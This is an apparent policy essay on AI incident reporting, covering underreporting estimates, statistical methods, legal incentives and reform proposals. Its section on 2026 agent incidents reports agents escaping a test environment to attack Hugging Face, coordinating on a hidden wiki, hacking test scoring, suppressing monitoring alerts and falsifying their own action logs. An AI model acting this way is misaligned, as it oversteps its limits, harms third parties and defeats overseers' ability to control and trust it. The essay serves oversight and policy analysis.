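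A separate test gives a rough idea of how many failures such comments miss. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. If the hospital's notes had failures at the same rate, about 15,700 were faulty and doctors commented on at most 3% of them. This estimate is uncertain because the products and consultations may have differed, and the paper found that the failure rate could range from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the reviewer was. At 97%, doctors would have commented on about 1% of faulty notes.

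Other industries report a far larger share of their incidents than the AI industry does. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported. Many of these collisions are hard for a pilot to miss, and at least ten reporting systems supplement the main one. When nearly every event is reported, a rise in reports probably means a rise in events, but that inference is much weaker for AI.

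A provider can estimate its own reporting rate by checking a random sample of conversations. Suppose it reviews 1,000 of its two million conversations, with users' permission, and finds five harmful failures. That suggests about 10,000 failures in total, so if the provider had received 100 reports, its reporting rate would be about 1%. The estimate is imprecise, because five failures in the sample are compatible with anything from about 3,000 to 23,000 overall, but it is still better than treating the 100 reports as the total number of failures.

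### What duplicates reveal about undiscovered flaws

Duplicate reports contain information about how many flaws nobody has found yet. They make up 30–40% of submissions to bug bounties, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022).

Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one group of testers finds 40 flaws in an AI system and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second group found 12 of the first group's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 flaws are also 30% of the total:

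40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two groups know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain undiscovered. A common correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 97.

This calculation assumes that finding a flaw in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. This assumption fails when the groups use the same methods. Suppose the system has 100 flaws, but both groups use a tool that can detect only 50 of them. They would find about 24 in common, and the formula would give 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which is the number of flaws the tool can detect. The testers already know of 46 flaws, so they would expect to find only four more, although 54 remain.

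AI tools could make this bias more common. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells security software, compared language models with the company's own code scanner. At one setting, Claude Opus 4.6 matched all the scanner's findings about malicious database commands, but only 8% of those about missing resource limits and none about insecure connections. The scanner's findings served as the reference, so the comparison can't show what the scanner missed. Two researchers who rely on the same model may agree because it misses the same flaws for both of them.

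*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows that the method can fail badly. It used incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the estimated range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 test runs. The estimates were about 54 actions too low on average, and nothing in the results indicated a problem. Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agents had changed by the end, produced ranges that contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 runs had been excluded for problems with the test, but counting them all as failures would still give 269 of 300, a large improvement. For flaw hunting, this suggests comparing groups that work very differently, such as professional attackers and ordinary customers.

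The estimate can also be too high. If the testers divide the product between them, they will have few flaws in common however many exist. Failing to recognise duplicates also inflates the estimate. In the example above, recognising only six of the 12 shared flaws as duplicates would double the estimated total to 200. Duplicates are hard to recognise in AI systems because two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness. Fox and colleagues traced their 618 verified findings about scribes to roughly 265 distinct errors by one way of grouping them, and to 352 to 529 by another.

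Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects a review has missed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) mentions an early study that covered 13 design reviews but couldn't check its estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for security flaws, in which one team reviews the code and leaves the flaws it finds unfixed to see whether another team finds them. Theodoro also cites a 2026 project that applied the method to security audits by language models.

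Ordinary bounty reports are less suitable for this estimate. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, counts a duplicate as an independent rediscovery if a different person submitted it, but different people may use the same tools. Providers also fix flaws between reports, so later testers can't find them. A provider that wants a usable estimate should have two groups test the same unchanged version of its model over the same period.

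### Finding a group that suffers more harm

Reports can also show that a product harms some users more than others. Suppose law firms are 10% of the email assistant's customers but send 25% of the reports. The assistant may fail them more often, or lawyers may report problems more readily. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to draw conclusions without knowing exactly how often each group reports.

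They start by dividing a group's share of reports by its share of users. The result is the product of two ratios:

over-representation = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harmful event divided by the average number. In the researchers' example, a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75, and the analyst assumes that no group exceeds the average number of reports per event by more than 25%. The group's rate of harm must then be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. For the law firms, the factor is 2.5. If they send at most twice as many reports per event as other customers, the assistant harms them at least 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 times as often.

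A factor calculated from eight reports means little, and an analyst who recalculates it after every new report will eventually see a high value by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which allow for repeated checking, and one of these tests works like a series of bets.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and the analyst wants an alarm only if the group sends more than 20% of reports. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1. In a simplified version, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the stake doesn't grow on average, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. An analyst who watches 29 groups and raises the alarm at 290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of any false alarm, no matter how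 long the test runs. If the group actually sends 40% of reports, the stake will typically reach 290 after about 56 reports. The full method adjusts the multipliers as reports arrive.

The researchers tried their tests on real VAERS reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. With the alarm set at twice a group's expected share, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Across all the tests and settings they tried, the alarm for young men came after 34 to 111 reports. Studies that later confirmed the pattern used more data. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

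Another experiment used real records of mortgage applications from 2019, but had to simulate who would have complained. The harm was being refused a mortgage despite a healthy level of debt relative to income. With the alarm threshold at 1.2 times a group's expected share, the betting test needed 403 to 638 reports on average, depending on who complained. The groups it flagged first had actually suffered this harm about 1.65 to 1.7 times as often as the average applicant. With the threshold at 1.8, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports. A faster, approximate test was less reliable. In one simulation, in which people with poor finances complained most, the groups it flagged had suffered the harm only 1.05 times as often as average.

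These tests guard against errors due to chance, but not errors due to wrong assumptions. The analyst has to know each group's share of users, which a provider often doesn't know if other companies build apps on its model. The analyst also has to choose the limit on over-reporting and can't check it against the reports. The basic version also treats reports as independent, so the doctor who wrote 151 comments could set off an alarm alone. Counting each person once would reduce that problem, although colleagues may still encourage one another to complain.

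### What reports, monitoring and testing miss

Providers have other ways to learn about their systems. They can monitor use, as Anthropic does with a system called Clio, which groups conversations by topic. They can also test models internally. Each method has different gaps:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Problems that nobody anticipated, including harm after a conversation ends | Harm that people don't notice, or notice and don't report |
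| Usage monitoring | Patterns across many conversations, including those of people who never complain | Events outside the provider's systems, and wrong answers that look normal |
| Internal testing | How often a known problem occurs under fixed conditions | Problems and uses that the testers didn't think of |

If a chatbot tells someone with symptoms of a heart attack to wait until morning, monitoring might show only an ordinary conversation that ended politely. The patient may never connect the advice with what happened later, or may not survive to report it. A test with a few hundred descriptions of symptoms could find this problem before release, but only if it included heart attacks.

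Systematic testing is also better at finding errors that busy users overlook. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes sometimes recorded a physical examination after a telephone consultation, when none could have taken place. A doctor who skims the note and signs it won't report the error.

Artificial test cases can be unrealistic. When Shah and colleagues asked clinicians to pick out the artificial cases, the clinicians recognised 86% of them, often because the conversation was too tidy. A model that does well on tidy conversations may perform poorly when people interrupt each other. Reports can supply realistic test cases if the provider has permission to use them and removes personal details.

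Reports are especially important for products that the provider can't monitor, such as downloaded models and services that don't keep customers' messages. The provider should make reporting easier for people who use these products.

### Measuring whether a loop closes

How often old flaws return is a better measure than the number of reports. Suppose a provider fixed 50 flaws last year and repeats the tests for all of them before each release. If four have come back, the recurrence rate is 8%. For a flaw that appears only some of the time, the provider has to record how often the test triggers it when closing the report, and count the flaw as returning if that rate later rises clearly above the recorded level. It is also useful to learn that a provider can't calculate its recurrence rate because it keeps no old tests.

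The time from a report to a verified fix shows how quickly the provider acts. "Verified" should mean that someone other than the engineer who made the fix has repeated the test. The figure also has to include open cases, because otherwise a provider could improve its average by never fixing the hard ones. Suppose a provider receives ten valid reports and fixes six after 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 days, while the other four are still open after 90 days. The average for the fixed flaws is about 23 days, but the median for all ten is 35.

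Other measures show where a loop breaks:

| Measure | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|
| Share of fixed flaws with a permanent test | The provider repairs individual cases and doesn't learn from them |
| Share of new reports that describe a known type of flaw | Training and release practices haven't changed |
| Share of serious flaws that outsiders find first | Internal tests don't resemble real use |
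| Share of transferable flaws that other providers hear about, and how many of them test for the flaw | Companies don't share information, or recipients don't act on it |
| Time from several similar notifications to a public warning | The authority collects reports without analysing them |

A provider can make most of these figures look better by changing its definitions. Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer the same candidate errors with strict and lenient instructions, and it accepted 9.3% under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. A provider that tightened its standard could similarly report far fewer valid flaws without improving its product. To detect this, the provider could have reviewers judge the same sample of old reports every year, without seeing the earlier decisions. If they accept fewer than before, the standard has changed, and the provider should recalculate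 its earlier figures before claiming progress.

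## Why reports go missing and what makes companies send them

A company that discovers a serious AI failure can often keep it secret for a while, and reporting it takes staff time and brings legal exposure and bad press. Reports go missing when a company expects reporting to hurt it more than silence would. In 2026, California's definition of an incident mattered more than the size of its fines, because state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report even the year's best-known case.

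### Fines and the chance of being caught

A company that weighs only money will report an incident if reporting costs less than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of being caught. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Suppose a report costs $200,000 in lawyers' and engineers' time. Reporting is then cheaper only if the company thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being caught. If the report would also cost it $5 million in lost business, staying silent is cheaper even if the company is certain to be caught.

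Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the company would be fined that much for not reporting, a report that costs €5 million is worth sending when the chance of being caught is above about 0.8%. TNW reports that the Commission's power to fine took effect in August 2026 and also covers incomplete information, so a company that sends a vague report could still be fined.

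The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover for failing to notify. But its article on fines isn't among the parts that apply early, so it appears to take effect only on 11 December 2027, fifteen months after the reporting duty began.

All these figures are maximums, and a first offender would probably pay much less.

### Costs that a fine leaves out

An incident that becomes public can bring lawsuits, official inquiries and lost customers. This may happen even if the company does not report the incident, since the news can come out in other ways. Reporting adds to the company's risk because it can make publicity more likely.

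Suppose publicity would cost the company $50 million, the incident has a 30% chance of coming out by itself, and preparing a report costs $200,000. Let r be the chance that the report makes public an incident that would otherwise have stayed secret. In millions of dollars, reporting adds an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.7 × r × 50. Silence adds 0.3 times the penalty for having hidden the incident. Reporting is therefore cheaper when the penalty is above (0.2 + 35r) / 0.3:

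| Chance that the report makes the incident public | Penalty needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.7 million |
| 10% | $12 million |
| 100% | $117 million |

The penalty for concealment includes the fine and everything else the company suffers for it, such as customers' anger at a cover-up. California's $1 million fine is enough to make a company report if the report stays secret, but far too little if it becomes public, which is a good argument for confidential reporting. According to the official digest of *SB 53*, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. However, secrecy removes the public pressure that seems to make software companies fix flaws faster.

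The calculation also depends on someone in the company knowing there is something to report. In late May 2026, OpenAI teams saw agents misbehaving and failed to raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A fine has no direct effect on an employee who sees an incident but doesn't recognise it. It may lead the company to improve its monitoring, but if the duty to report starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident, the company also has a reason not to look for incidents.

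### Learning and punishment in other industries

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because the two goals require opposite designs. An employee who expects a fine won't volunteer an honest account of their own error, but a regulator can't use reports without names to punish anyone. In most of the nine industries they studied, regulators run the mandatory systems and agencies without enforcement powers run the ones meant for learning. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want many reports, since a long list of accidents reflects badly on it.

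Holding companies accountable can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care.

The same research shows that companies use gaps in definitions to avoid reporting. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report such thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the gap had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. Carmakers behaved similarly when the US road safety agency was unclear about which documents they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled cars for the same problem.

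Fear of legal consequences also discourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports as evidence, though what they would actually do may differ. Companies that fear lawsuits can also keep fewer written records, which leaves investigators with little to find.

Near misses give an industry many more chances to learn than accidents do. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Most systems for reporting them are voluntary, and researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished, since no one got hurt.

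#### Aviation, railways and medical devices

The best-known confidential system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1975. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs it for the US aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement except in certain cases, such as accidents and crimes. By 2023 the system had received over two million reports, or roughly 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had shown.

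Confidentiality alone isn't enough to get companies to report. American railways have a confidential reporting system similar to aviation's, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies (3%) joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA involved the aviation industry early in the design of its system, which may explain part of the difference in participation.

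Medical device makers, by contrast, must by law report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers send 90% of the reports in the agency's central database because the law requires it.

Many of these reports arrive late. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturers' reports about events between 2019 and 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days and 9% took more than six months. Another 15% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time. The study couldn't count events that manufacturers never reported.

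These records don't show whether confidentiality or compulsion works better. Pilots describe their own flights, while device makers report problems with products they want to keep selling. An AI company is more like a device maker and its engineers are more like pilots, so it would make sense to give the company a duty to report and its staff a protected channel. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily, partly because AI companies compete intensely and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes.

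### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They were taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. Information about this and an earlier incident came out in stages:

| Date | Who learned what | How |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Some OpenAI teams saw agents misbehaving | Internal observation |
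| July | OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face told it, by OpenAI's account |
| 16 July | The public learned that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 21 July | The public learned that the agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI's announcement |
| 26 August | The public learned how the agents had organised the attack | Reports by OpenAI and outside investigators |
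| Early September | The public learned that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki to exchange messages | Outside researchers and the press |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which noticed before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) then announced a review with outside advisers and promised a technical report. Hugging Face would probably have kept asking who had attacked it, so OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent.

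The unused German wiki had no such victim. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two researchers discovered the agents' activity by searching the open web. OpenAI already knew about it, but acknowledged it only after weeks of silence, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The two cases fit the simple model of incentives, since OpenAI was quick to disclose the incident that was likely to come out anyway and slow to disclose the one that might have stayed hidden. However, two cases can't establish a pattern, and the Hugging Face break-in was also far more serious.

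Merken and Scarcella report that after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, writes that Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its AI systems. OpenAI's disclosure may have made it easier for the others to follow, since readers who already knew about it would be less shocked by a second and third case.

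#### Below California's threshold

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local writes that the law didn't cover the wiki or the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models either.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why it wasn't obvious whether the attack had to be reported. It injured nobody and did limited damage, so only the law's rule on models that deceive their developer could apply. They thought the hardest condition to show would be a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and that the attack arguably met the rule's other conditions.

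Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators reported on 26 August that many had. The state's official had announced the conclusion sixteen days earlier, before the public could see some of the most relevant evidence. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are meant to produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require the information before anyone has to report.

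A state spokesperson replied that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable in general, since the state would learn nothing about AI from a report of a stolen laptop. But it is a weak defence here, because an AI system's own behaviour caused the incident.

The high threshold also makes compliance hard to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If few events qualify, an absence of reports could mean that companies are obeying the law or ignoring it.

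State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits. These might have revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment if the auditors had looked there, though nobody can check either claim now.

#### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. The attack was thus reportable under EU law but not under California law, although OpenAI is headquartered in California.

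According to TNW, after OpenAI filed its report on the wiki, a Commission spokesperson told Reuters that such reports have to be precise about what the company will do next. The Commission could fine a company for an incomplete report, but it had announced no action against OpenAI when TNW published its article.

A report to the AI Office doesn't by itself help other developers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with the rest of the industry.

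#### What outside investigators added

The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

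They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used a shared message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small successful falsifications.

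METR's account suggests that other developers should look for impossible tasks, prevent agents from communicating through shared tools, and keep logs where agents can't alter them, as well as store answers more securely. Safer storage alone might have been enough if the agents had simply wanted to steal answers. A regulator's form with a date and a short description would not have shown the need for the other measures.

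OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response and planned fixes. Mission Local notes that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

METR acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but an investigator that needs a company's invitation can't be fully independent, even if it is honest.

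### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices. The suit relies on laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, so SB 53's threshold and $1 million limit don't apply.

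OpenAI had faced growing legal trouble for months. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes a state subpoena, along with reports that a federal consumer protection inquiry would likely escalate. Defending such cases could easily cost more than SB 53's maximum fine.

The lawsuit could make companies less candid. Boone writes that the attorney general cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company might reasonably advise against publishing similar findings. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

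On the other hand, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. It alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. The court has not ruled on these allegations. If it punishes concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves, the case could encourage companies to be more open.

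A company that published everything and one that hid everything might both lose a nuisance case, because the danger to the public was the same. To preserve the incentive to report, the company that published would have to pay noticeably less.

### Proposals for reform

#### Near misses

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. Authorities would then learn about dangerous behaviour before it hurts anyone, which SB 53 mostly doesn't achieve.

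The main objections to reporting near misses are that there would be too many reports and that the duty would be vague. If AI resembles the industries where near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, a developer with three harmful events might have up to 900 near misses. It is also unclear whether an agent that tries a password, fails and gives up "could have caused harm". Vague duties let companies decide what to leave out, as the carmakers did.

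One solution would be to require prompt reports only when an agent gets past a barrier, and regular totals of failed attempts. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to combine and anonymise some reports. But there are so few frontier developers that a well-informed reader could often guess which one an anonymous report describes.

#### Training, testing and internal use

GovAI wants the reporting duty to cover models that a company hasn't released, as do Arnold and Llerena. Developers usually run their most capable models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

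One objection to reporting test results is that tests are supposed to provoke bad behaviour, so if every bad result led to a report, a company could improve its record by testing less. Arnold and Llerena recognise this danger and want the law to set minimum requirements for risk assessments. Making the duty to report depend on where the effects occur would also help. A company would then have to report an incident if its model reached another company's server, but not if the model attacked a dummy server inside the test environment.

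The number of reports may be manageable. If OpenAI had reported each of the 80 or so losses of control mentioned in the complaint, a small office could have read them all. But the number could be higher, because other developers may define a loss of control more broadly and agents are becoming more common.

#### Independent investigation

GovAI proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued for a permanent agency to conduct them. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but can't issue regulations. Wei and Heim write that this makes companies more willing to cooperate.

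A thorough investigation would need far more than six days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Answering these questions could take weeks or months and require deep access to the company's systems.

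Companies would resist mainly because that access would show investigators valuable trade secrets. Cost is another problem. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its short investigation, and much of its analysis depended on AI agents that it described as often unreliable. A public agency would need its own computing budget, as well as staff who could earn much more at the companies they investigate. It would probably have to choose a few cases a year, and without a legal right of access, the companies under investigation would make that choice.

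#### Records and attribution

GovAI wants the law to specify which records developers must keep, so that investigators can examine them later. The wiki activity dates from the spring, and outsiders revealed it around the start of September. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost most of the evidence by then. A legal minimum would also limit the incentive for companies to write less down for fear of lawsuits.

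But keeping every log puts customers' privacy at risk. Logs from a public product contain private conversations, and a large store of them would attract thieves. A rule could require companies to keep logs of internal tests, which contain few personal details, for a long time, and to keep logs of customers' use that long only after the company suspects an incident.

GovAI also wants more reliable ways to determine whose agent caused an incident, which would help victims know whom to call. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was for another five days. Any identifying mark would have to work even when agents falsify their records, and open-weight models would be hard to include because users can remove the mark.

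#### Safe harbours for companies

A safe harbour would protect companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting an incident. GovAI recommends trying this in pilot programmes, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The earlier calculation supports such protection, because companies can fear losing much more in lawsuits than they would pay in any fine for not reporting. The survey of physicians also supports it.

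A company could use a report to escape responsibility for carelessness. Suppose a developer ignores warnings for two months, its agents damage a hospital's records, and it files a report the next morning. If the report prevented the hospital from suing, the public would get the information, but the hospital would have to cover its own losses.

A narrower protection would stop prosecutors and victims from using the report itself as evidence, but they could still bring cases over the event based on what they learned in other ways. The protection could lapse if the company reported late, lied or had acted deliberately. IAPS wants penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would make it harder to gain protection with a misleading account.

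Even this version has drawbacks. In California's case against OpenAI, the attorney general might have to show that the office's own investigation didn't start from a protected report. Companies would also have a reason to put as much damaging material as possible into their reports. A pilot could show whether the extra candour is worth these drawbacks, if someone compared the number and detail of reports before and after.

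#### A federal law

A national duty to report would cover developers in every state and could bring reports to agencies with national security expertise, which Arnold and Llerena expect state governments to lack. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four cosponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) on 23 July. Merken and Scarcella also describe federal legislation that would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even before any harm results.

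One argument against relying on Congress is that California, New York and Illinois already have laws, while the federal bills are still pending. If Congress overrode state laws and adopted an equally narrow definition, the country would have one inadequate reporting duty instead of three. A broad federal definition would be an improvement only if the agency had enough staff to read the reports.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company that has already disclosed its problems benefits when its competitors must do the same. Arnold and Llerena note that under voluntary disclosure, the most open companies attract the most scrutiny. A large company can also bear the cost of new rules more easily than a small rival, so its support isn't proof that the rules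 are good for the public.

### Voluntary sharing alongside a duty

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members share information about flaws, prefers to keep voluntary sharing separate from reports to governments because it expects reporting duties to discourage sharing. This is consistent with what Wei and Heim found in other industries, where systems meant for learning usually have no power to punish.

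A separate channel can also be faster. An engineer who notices that a jailbreak works on several companies' models could warn the other companies the same afternoon, before lawyers have decided whether it counts as an incident.

But voluntary sharing depends on companies wanting to share, and the railways show that this can fail badly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also found that details of how members implement and use the Forum's agreement were unclear. The agreement was in force during the events of 2026, and members may have warned one another privately, but the public learned about the wiki from two people using a search engine.

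CSET recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, and Wei and Heim also think mandatory reporting alone would miss too much. The mandatory and voluntary channels could have different rules. A company would have to tell an authority about serious incidents, and face a penalty large enough to matter if it didn't. It could share near misses and technical lessons through a body that can't punish it, as pilots do with NASA. Sharing a lesson there wouldn't excuse the company from reporting the incident, and the body would pass on what it heard only in emergencies.

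Cases that belong in both channels are difficult. If one developer warns another that the recipient's agents have broken into a hospital, the recipient now knows about a serious incident and should have to report it. A rule that protected the recipient's silence would let companies use the voluntary channel to hide incidents. The protection should therefore cover the warning and the company that sent it, but the recipient should still have to report its own incident.
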